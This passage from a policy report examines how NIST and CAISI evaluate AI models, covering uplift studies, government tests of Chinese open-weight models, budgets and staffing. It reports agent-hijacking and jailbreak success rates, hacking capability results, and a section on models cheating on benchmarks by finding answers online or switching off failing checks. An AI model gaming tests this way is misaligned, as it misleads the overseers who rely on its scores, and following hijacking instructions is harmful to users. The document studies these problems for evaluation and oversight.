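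Users cannot reliably judge every risk. The television application had a risk of 0 for revealing spoilers based on field testers' answers, but annotators who read the field testing dialogues gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. Part of the gap may arise because annotators also counted it as a violation when the application withheld information it was allowed to give. But users who have not seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler.

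Annotators also seem to have found it hard to judge consistently whether an application had broken its rules. They decided that it had in 29% of the initial judgements that gave a definite answer. In a second, calibrated set the figure was 18%, though the two sets may cover different dialogues.

Across the pilot, Greenberg and colleagues found that users and annotators were more favourable than unfavourable. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and broken rules. But the evidence for superfluous information looks weak. Annotators' field testing scores for it were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for three applications doing different tasks, and scores for real applications would hardly ever be so close. Annotators made only 65 annotations in that category, so the calculation may well have filled gaps with a shared value.

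In its early plans, NIST expected field testing to involve a "large number of human interactions", but the pilot's 19 testers were too few for precise scores. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an average from all 19 would have a 95% interval of about 1.2 points either side. A larger study would take longer. NIST published the pilot's evaluation plan in 2024 and its report in November 2025. It also requires its own research protection office to approve tests with users before anyone enrols.

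### Uplift: people with AI against people without it

ARIA asks users whether an application was helpful, which is different from finding out whether it helped. Some people would have planned the same meal as quickly with a cookbook. Uplift studies deal with this by including a group without the AI:

uplift = average result of people with AI − average result of people without it

The researcher assigns people to the two groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average in skill and motivation. On 24 November 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on such studies, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Some studies are meant to measure "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks", a question raised in America's AI Action Plan. Others address security officials' concern about whether AI would help somebody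 build a weapon.

Suppose 40 junior accountants look for errors in a set of company accounts, 20 with a model and 20 without. Graders who don't know which group each person was in mark the work out of 100. The averages are 62 with the model and 50 without, so the uplift is 12 points. If marks in each group have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is:

√(20² ÷ 20 + 20² ÷ 20) = 6.3 points

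The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the model might help a lot or not at all. The study would need about 90 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 12 points, and about 350 to have the same chance of detecting 6 points. Giving everyone a similar test beforehand reduces the number needed, because the researcher can then adjust for how good each person already was. If the earlier and later marks have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about half as many people.

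It is harder to test enough participants when the task is slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people attempted a complex procedure using either OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, or the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give statistically significant results, but the paper reports that observing how people worked with the model was still useful. o1 had been released about a year before the paper came out, so even a clear result would have applied to an old model.

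The biology pilot was right to give its second group internet access, because otherwise the measured uplift would have included whatever a search engine provides. But its definition of "real uplift" requires more than a difference in averages. AI must raise an unskilled person's abilities enough for them to carry out the task competently. If a model raised everybody's mark from 30 to 42 when a working result needed 70, the average uplift would be 12 points, but nobody could produce a working result. The same average would be alarming if it came from a few people jumping past 70. Studies of dangerous abilities should therefore report both the averages and how many people in each group succeed.

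*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the methodological challenges of uplift studies and ways to solve them. One obvious difficulty is that AI is now hard to keep away from people. If a fifth of the accountants in the group without AI secretly used an equally good model on their phones, the expected measured uplift would fall from 12 points to 9.6. This kind of error would make a product look slightly worse than it is in a productivity study, and would make a model look safer than it is in a study of biological risk.

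Participants also differ from the people they stand in for. A volunteer who spends an afternoon on a harmless laboratory procedure has much less time and determination than a terrorist might have, and may not know how to use a model effectively. Finding no uplift among such volunteers is only weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Which of these a standards body should run

Of the three methods, an uplift study gives the most valid measure of what AI does for people, because it is the only one with a comparison group. If a public safety agency wants software to watch its cameras unattended, however, accuracy on hidden footage matters more than how well a person works with the software. ARIA is the best of the three for finding problems nobody thought to test for, but its scores are not yet precise enough to base decisions on.

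Tests on hidden data are faster and cheaper than studies with people. NIST could probably run a new model on all three AITE tests within days, whereas researchers running a study with 90 people have to recruit, train and supervise them, then pay graders. When the government has a model for at most 30 days before release, it can't count on finishing an uplift study that it has not already prepared. Testers could run the hidden tests on every model and save the studies with people for models that do much better than earlier ones.

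AITE's main disadvantage is secrecy, because outsiders can't check its answer keys, just as they can't check those of a classified benchmark. ARIA published its prompts and questionnaires, so outsiders could easily see that the meal planner's score depended on hamburgers. An uplift study of office work could be just as open and publish every anonymised result, but a study of weapons could not.

Of these, AITE most needs a standards body. A hospital with unpublished genetic data is unlikely to give them to an AI company, and a developer doesn't want a competitor to grade its model. A university would be more neutral, but its grants end, and hidden tests are most valuable when somebody protects and renews them for many years. NIST already does this for face recognition. In its guidance on ARIA, NIST describes itself as a neutral party that tests only the systems their owners submit, which means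 that developers can keep weak models off the leaderboard.

NIST has less of an advantage in tests with people. Universities routinely run experiments on human subjects and have ethics boards, laboratories and volunteers. Companies can run far bigger trials by giving a new feature to a random half of their users, but they also choose the task and decide whether to publish the results. For ordinary productivity studies, NIST would do more good by writing a method for others to follow and asking them to register their plans in advance than by recruiting participants itself.

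Studies of dangerous uplift are an exception. They need models with reduced safeguards, which developers already give CAISI, and specialists who can choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. CAISI can find those specialists through the TRAINS task force, and could have a university laboratory run the experiment under its supervision.

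## What government evaluations of released models have found

CAISI has published evaluations that compare models from three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai) with American models. All three companies release their models' weights, so CAISI can usually download a model and test it without the developer's help. These evaluations are the best public evidence of how well CAISI tests models, because it shares most of what it learns about American models only with their developers.

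### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST didn't say in the announcement how many were private.

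The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI found larger differences in security. It tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American models. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% would matter less to most users than 60% against 5%. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist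 Party narratives as the American models.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had tested on eight benchmarks, was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. A month earlier, the private testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked the model second in the world, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI's scores suggest that both judgements could be reasonable. Kimi beat Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions (84% to 79%) and on both maths benchmarks, but did worse on the two hacking benchmarks and on repairing software (56% to 67%). Its rank therefore depends heavily on how the tester weights each subject.

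The censorship results depended on language. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the problem. The AI Action Plan called for this kind of test, but CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no censorship results.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

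On 1 May 2026, CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished. One was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) again used nine capability benchmarks, but dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. That left PortBench as the only unpublished capability test. These are the percentages from the two reports, except for ExploitBench:

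| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting programs | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | not reported |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
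| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

CAISI ran the Chinese models on cloud servers, using their developers' recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort. It first reproduced each developer's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. For tasks that require an agent, it used a standard agent from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and gave every model the same limit on how much text it could read and write. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

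The maths benchmarks are nearly useless for comparing these models, because every model scores above 90% on them. V4 Pro averages 80% on the seven public benchmarks and Opus 4.6 averages 81%. On the two unpublished benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 45% and Opus 4.6 averages 62%.

The unpublished tests thus contradict the developers' claims about their own models. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 18 points below Opus 4.6. Training on public test questions, or on exercises like them, may explain part of the discrepancy. It can't explain all of it, because V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking puzzles. The Chinese models may also be worse at tasks that require many steps in a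 row, as both the puzzles and PortBench do.

GLM-5.2 did fairly well on security. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist CAISI's automated attack search for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American models. CAISI based that comparison on a single kind of attack.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve similar work without the stated purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

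### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, it used the equation from NIST's work on mixed models, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. Each of the five subjects has equal weight, as does each benchmark within a subject.
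2. Put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1260.
3. Compare the model with earlier American ones. V4 Pro was about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before it.

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10 to the power 460/400). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance.

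CAISI gives V4 Pro's ability a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. If GPT-5 was at about 800, like V4 Pro, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters much more. If V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 on the chosen benchmarks, its estimated ability would have been 200 points higher and its lag two months instead of eight. CAISI also weighted each subject equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, had as much influence as the three maths tests together.

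CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In a separate estimate of hacking ability, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

The four-month lag corresponded to a large gap in capability, because the best American models had improved sharply in the meantime. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two months earlier, reached 57%. A lag in months measures how long ago the best American models were at the same level, and it doesn't predict how long a Chinese developer will take to reach the current one.

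### Joint evaluations with the United Kingdom

CAISI and UK AISI first worked together on unreleased models. In late 2024 NIST announced joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology and software development. They found o1 largely comparable to other models of the time, except that it solved several cryptography puzzles that the others could not.

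Their evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was more urgent because Moonshot, which released the model on 16 July 2026, planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone could download it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice of what the model could do.

The assessment covered only hacking and used two main tests. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Six days earlier, a CAISI report had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores, which is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

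The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that UK AISI uses. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models had managed six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

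The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it built in on purpose, so the result is a poor guide to how K3 would perform against a well-run company. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain why K3 trails US models by so much. The institutes' tests measured only what K3 can do, so they can't show whether distillation is the cause.

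### GLM-5.3 and the outside estimates

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

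Other testers agreed. GLM-5.3 also ranked first among open-weight models in the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. On that index, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) described this as the firm's best result for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

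Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in simulated tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would develop exploits without refusing.

Outside testers disagreed more about GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models, while CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest ones. The companies tested it on investigating security incidents and finding flaws, whereas CAISI mostly tested whether it could exploit flaws. A model could easily be better at investigating incidents and finding flaws than at exploiting them.

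UK AISI's results are the most useful check on CAISI's because UK AISI used different tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, and CAISI had also placed it level with Opus 4.6. In longer attacks on the simulated network, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the model was strongest on short technical tasks. CAISI's estimate of a lag of about four months therefore seems right for short tasks and too low for long attacks.

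UK AISI found that V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks. On the network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. These results cover only hacking, so they can't confirm CAISI's overall estimate of eight months, but they fit it better than they fit DeepSeek's suggestion of two months.

### Whether the tests favour American models

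When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to NIST, CAISI must also help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. That duty and Lutnick's enthusiasm for the result give CAISI an incentive to produce findings that favor American models.

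Since CAISI took its present form in June 2025, every model evaluation on NIST's list of the centre's news has had a Chinese model as its subject, with American models included only for comparison. Even if every score is accurate, this selection could favour American developers, because readers would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American models, which might have just as many.

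An evaluation's result can also depend on which model is used for comparison, as it did for the cost of V4 Pro. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much less capable nor much more expensive per unit of text. On seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, which was about as good on short hacking tasks but cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro's $0.28. CAISI's comparison is better for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, while UK AISI's is better for estimating how much cheaper a given level of hacking has become.

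Several of CAISI's choices and findings favoured the Chinese models, however. It used the prompt that raised GLM-5.2's maths scores. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the American alternative on five of seven benchmarks, after the first evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. It said that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. Its estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in hacking was at the low end of UK AISI's range of four to seven months. CAISI would probably not have done all of this if it were distorting its results to please the commerce secretary.

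CAISI says it tests Chinese models because the AI Action Plan requires it to. It also says that unpublished benchmarks avoid the problem of models having seen the questions, and that it committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. Outsiders can't verify that commitment, because CAISI did not publish the list in advance. CAISI then changed the list within three months, though not in a way that clearly favours either side. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly.

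Outsiders can check much of the work. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run eight of the nine capability benchmarks with the same agent and settings. CAISI also publishes the equation behind its lag estimates. But PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard questions are private, and the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 omit transcripts and question-level results. Critics therefore can't recalculate V4 Pro's lag after leaving out ARC-AGI-2 or giving maths double weight. CAISI could make this possible by publishing every model's result on every task and identifying the private tasks only by number.

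### Models that cheat

Even fairly chosen tests can give misleading scores if a model finds the answers instead of working them out. In November 2025, NIST described how CAISI had searched transcripts of its earlier tests for cheating. CAISI used a language model to read the transcripts, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating.

Some models looked up solutions online during tests. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model must break into a system or study its files to find a secret piece of text. Competitors often post their solutions online afterwards. GPT-5 found the answer on the web three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-Bench Verified, in which models must repair old faults in real software, o3 twice downloaded a newer version that already contained the fix. Writing new questions won't prevent this if the answers are online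 by the time of the test. NIST's tests on unpublished data should be much less vulnerable.

Some models satisfied the scoring script without doing the task. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that would not have worked as real fixes, for example by switching off the check that was failing. On CVE-Bench, models have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to freeze the server, but instead it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the script counted that as a success.

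Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, but its effect on a score depends on the number of tasks. Five undeserved passes on SWE-Bench Verified's 498 tasks raise a score by one percentage point. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and at least three of them had loopholes that several models found. A model that passed all three by cheating would score 20 percentage points too high.

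Cheating can also distort comparisons between models, because it takes skill. All the models that NIST named as cheating successfully were American. If CAISI left those runs in its comparisons with DeepSeek, they would have slightly exaggerated the American lead. Newer Chinese models may have caught up at cheating too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model sometimes got correct answers by cheating when Irregular tested it.

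Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing, and all of them tried to guess the secret text on at least one Cybench challenge. Some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. These guesses don't affect the score, though they could matter to a company deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

Transcripts can also reveal testers' mistakes. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally left one Cybench answer in a file the models could open. It plans to adopt a version of CVE-Bench whose developers have closed several loopholes. Automated review can miss kinds of cheating that its instructions don't cover, so CAISI's counts of cheating are minimums.

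### What official tests have added

CAISI has contributed most by testing subjects that developers left out. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, and CAISI tested all three. A company that wants an open-weight model to handle its email can use the hijacking results directly. CAISI also gave the public a reason to doubt the developers' claims about V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It could do this largely because it had a benchmark that nobody could have trained on.

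Official testers have not usually been the first to report results. NIST released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out, while Axios had reported Graphistry's and Semgrep's results by 25 June. Anyone could have downloaded and used the model during that month. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week, but the institutes ran fewer tests. Official testers reached much the same conclusion as Epoch AI and Irregular about how GLM-5.3 ranked among open-weight models, and the official assessment added little to what those two private testers reported.

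CAISI has published least about biology, the area where private testers would find it hardest to replace a government. Its biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look more dangerous on this test than one that refused most questions but answered a few crucial ones correctly. CAISI may have tested correctness privately, and there are good reasons not to publish the details, but its published work does not show whether any of the models it evaluated would help someone make a biological weapon.

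## What money, staff, computing power and access the work needs

The main costs of an evaluation are writing and checking the tasks, running them, grading the answers, analysing the results, providing secure facilities, and getting access to the model. A tester needs biologists to check whether a model's answers about biology are correct, and their time can easily cost more than the computing.

### What one evaluation costs

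The cost of running the tasks is the easiest to estimate:

running cost = tasks × repeats × cost per run × models

For example, if each attempt at a task costs $4, testing 10 models 5 times on each of 500 tasks would cost 10 × 5 × 500 × $4 = $100,000.

Actual prices vary widely. In UK AISI's 2026 comparison on short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. If those were the prices of single attempts, the same 25,000 runs would cost $7,000 or $312,500. Long agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars per attempt, and at $200 each, the runs would cost $5 million. So $4 is a reasonable guess for short agent tasks but far too low for long ones.

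Writing good tasks can cost more than running them. The 510 labelled contracts that Bowyer and colleagues mentioned cost about $2 million, or $3,900 each. At that price, writing 500 tasks would cost about 20 times as much as running them does in the illustration. The tester pays for the tasks only once, so the writing cost per model falls from $200,000 with 10 models to $50,000 with 40. If the tasks leak after the tenth model, the tester has to pay for new ones.

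These prices also affect how often to repeat each task. For a given budget, the number of repeats that gives the smallest error in generalised accuracy is:

√((variance within tasks ÷ variance between tasks) × (writing cost per task and model ÷ cost per run))

In the earlier example of a model that scores 70%, the two variances were 0.05 and 0.16. If each task costs $3,900 to write and the tester uses it on 10 models, the writing cost is $390 per model. If each run costs $4, the formula gives 5.5 repeats per task, so five is about right. If each run costs $200, the formula gives less than one, so the tester should run each task once and spend the rest of the money on more tasks.

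Automated judges make grading cheaper, but people still have to check them. If people read a tenth of the 25,000 transcripts in the illustration, at five minutes each, they need about 210 hours, which costs $21,000 at $100 an hour. Studies with human participants cost more. The accounting study that needed 350 people to detect a 6-point uplift would cost $175,000 if each participant received $500, not including graders' pay.

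Federal salaries give a rough estimate of what testers' time costs. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for most of the new technical posts for CAISI, and benefits add about 37%. A thorough test that takes five such people four weeks would cost $75,000–90,000 per model in staff time, compared with $10,000 for running the tasks in the illustration. Staff are probably CAISI's main expense for ordinary benchmarks, but computing may cost more for long agent tasks.

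Secure facilities and access are harder to price. A secure building costs about the same whether testers use it for one model or twenty, so it makes sense for agencies to share one. A developer may let official testers use its model for free, which could save them hundreds of thousands of dollars on long tasks. But a developer that pays for the computing can decide how much the testers get.

### What CAISI receives

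The $55 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on 30 September, is for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. Some descriptions of CAISI's budget are several times too high, including that of Cummings (2026), who wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that the centre had received this sum.

The figure comes from Public Law 119-74, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The explanatory statement that accompanied the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. NIST's budget submission gives slightly higher figures of $56 million and $11 million.

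Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it added half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies update their technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) covers the original award, and MeriTalk reported that $10 million of it would go to the Commerce Department for what is now CAISI.

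NIST's budget only partly confirms the loan. It lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025, which may be an instalment, and none for 2026. CAISI could have carried money over between years, so it is plausible that it had $15 million available, but $10–11 million is better supported as its regular budget.

These are the main proposals for the centre's future funding:

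| Proposal | Amount for CAISI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| President's budget for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Request to Congress |
| House spending bill for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Committee recommendation |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by a House committee |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Not introduced |

In June, NIST's budget officials put the president's request for CAISI at $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). They seem to have included in CAISI's increase an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million that covers all of NIST's AI work.

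The $15 million in the House bill would pay for more than testing. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) directs NIST to spend part of it on grants for AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' location. If the grants took $5 million, CAISI would have $10 million for everything else, the same amount as in 2026.

The other two bills would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer attributed the $20 million to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

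Congress has often given NIST less than it asked for. In March 2024, NIST requested another $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI (NIST, 2024), but its laboratory budget stayed at $857.2 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Funding for fiscal 2027 is still being negotiated, and the current stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

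### How NIST would spend $16 million more

The president's request would add about $16 million and 34 posts to CAISI. Grouping the budget's detailed lines gives this split:

| Type of spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million | 32% |
| Research contracts and other services | $5.7 million | 35% |
| Equipment, maintenance, communications and utilities | $4.1 million | 25% |
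| Grants, supplies, travel and other costs | $1.2 million | 8% |

NIST's budget has no separate line for computing, which could fall under equipment, utilities or services. The 34 posts include research scientists, evaluation scientists, an AI standards architect and two senior specialists in attacking computer systems. NIST budgets for only 25 full-time staff in the first year because it expects the posts to be vacant for a quarter of the time.

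NIST predicts that CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the $16 million increase and four without it. By 2029 the figures would be twelve and five. The increase works out at $4 million for each extra report in 2027, but it would also pay for confidential tests, research and guidance, so the number of reports is a crude measure of its value. A one-page comparison also counts the same as a long study of whether a model helps people to make weapons.

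### The British comparison

UK AISI has a much larger budget. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one, which implies a British budget of nearly $90 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. The two reports differ on CAISI's budget but roughly agree on UK AISI's.

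UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff, so it can spend up to twice as much per person. That could pay for higher salaries, outside contractors or long agent tests. The extra money may help explain why UK AISI built the 32-step network attack that both institutes used to assess Kimi K3. But the two budgets may not cover the same things. For example, CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies through the TRAINS task force, and its $10 million doesn't include their salaries.

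### What NIST's other work loses

Some people worry that AI will take money from NIST's older duties, such as measurement research. NIST's laboratory funding did fall by $13.25 million in fiscal 2026, while its AI funding rose. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (March 2026) explained that NIST would protect its priorities, including AI, and spread the cut over its other areas.

Core metrology, the research and services behind NIST's traditional measurements, lost the most. Its funding fell from $389 million to $332 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and its authorised posts fell from 1,308 to 1,188. AI gained $5 million and 12 posts in the same period, which makes it a much smaller part of the shift than quantum science, which gained $28 million, or biotechnology, which gained $16 million.

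The president's request for 2027 would cut deeper:

- fundamental and applied metrology by $52.9 million, or 21%
- quantum science by $29.5 million, or 32%
- biotechnology by $20.4 million, or 35%
- six other research areas by $42.3 million in total

AI would be the only research area to grow under the president's request. The other programmes would lose $145 million, and giving them CAISI's entire $16 million increase would still leave them with a cut of $129 million. The administration wants a smaller NIST, and AI is a minor part of the reason. The House committee would give CAISI a much smaller increase than the president requested, but it would also give the laboratories slightly less, $725 million against $729 million.

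The cuts could still damage AI testing. NIST's first tests on unpublished data include tuning quantum dots and checking genetic variants, and it needs physicists and biologists to write and check more tasks like these. The request keeps the same number of posts in both fields but cuts their funding by about a third, so the scientists would have much less money for equipment and outside research.

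Unfunded assignments also use up staff time. The House Appropriations Committee wants NIST to produce a framework for AI security and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days, and to find AI resources for small businesses and review them every two years. It attaches no specific sum to any of these assignments. If each took three people half a year, it would use 1.5 person-years, probably from some of the same people who write test methods. The trade association ACT says underfunding has impaired NIST's validation of encryption products. If ACT is right, that program shows what can happen when duties grow faster than staff.

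### Hiring and keeping testers

CAISI can't easily compete with AI companies on pay. A salary of $169,279 is high for the federal government, but frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, plus shares. A researcher who leaves a developer for CAISI may also have to give up those shares to avoid a conflict of interest. People still take these jobs for the influence or the public service, but those attractions depend on the centre being stable and officials listening to it.

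CAISI's leadership and staffing have not been stable. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, the next director resigned within a few months, and ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was filling in. The centre has also lost other staff. NIST had already asked its outside advisers in March how to speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers".

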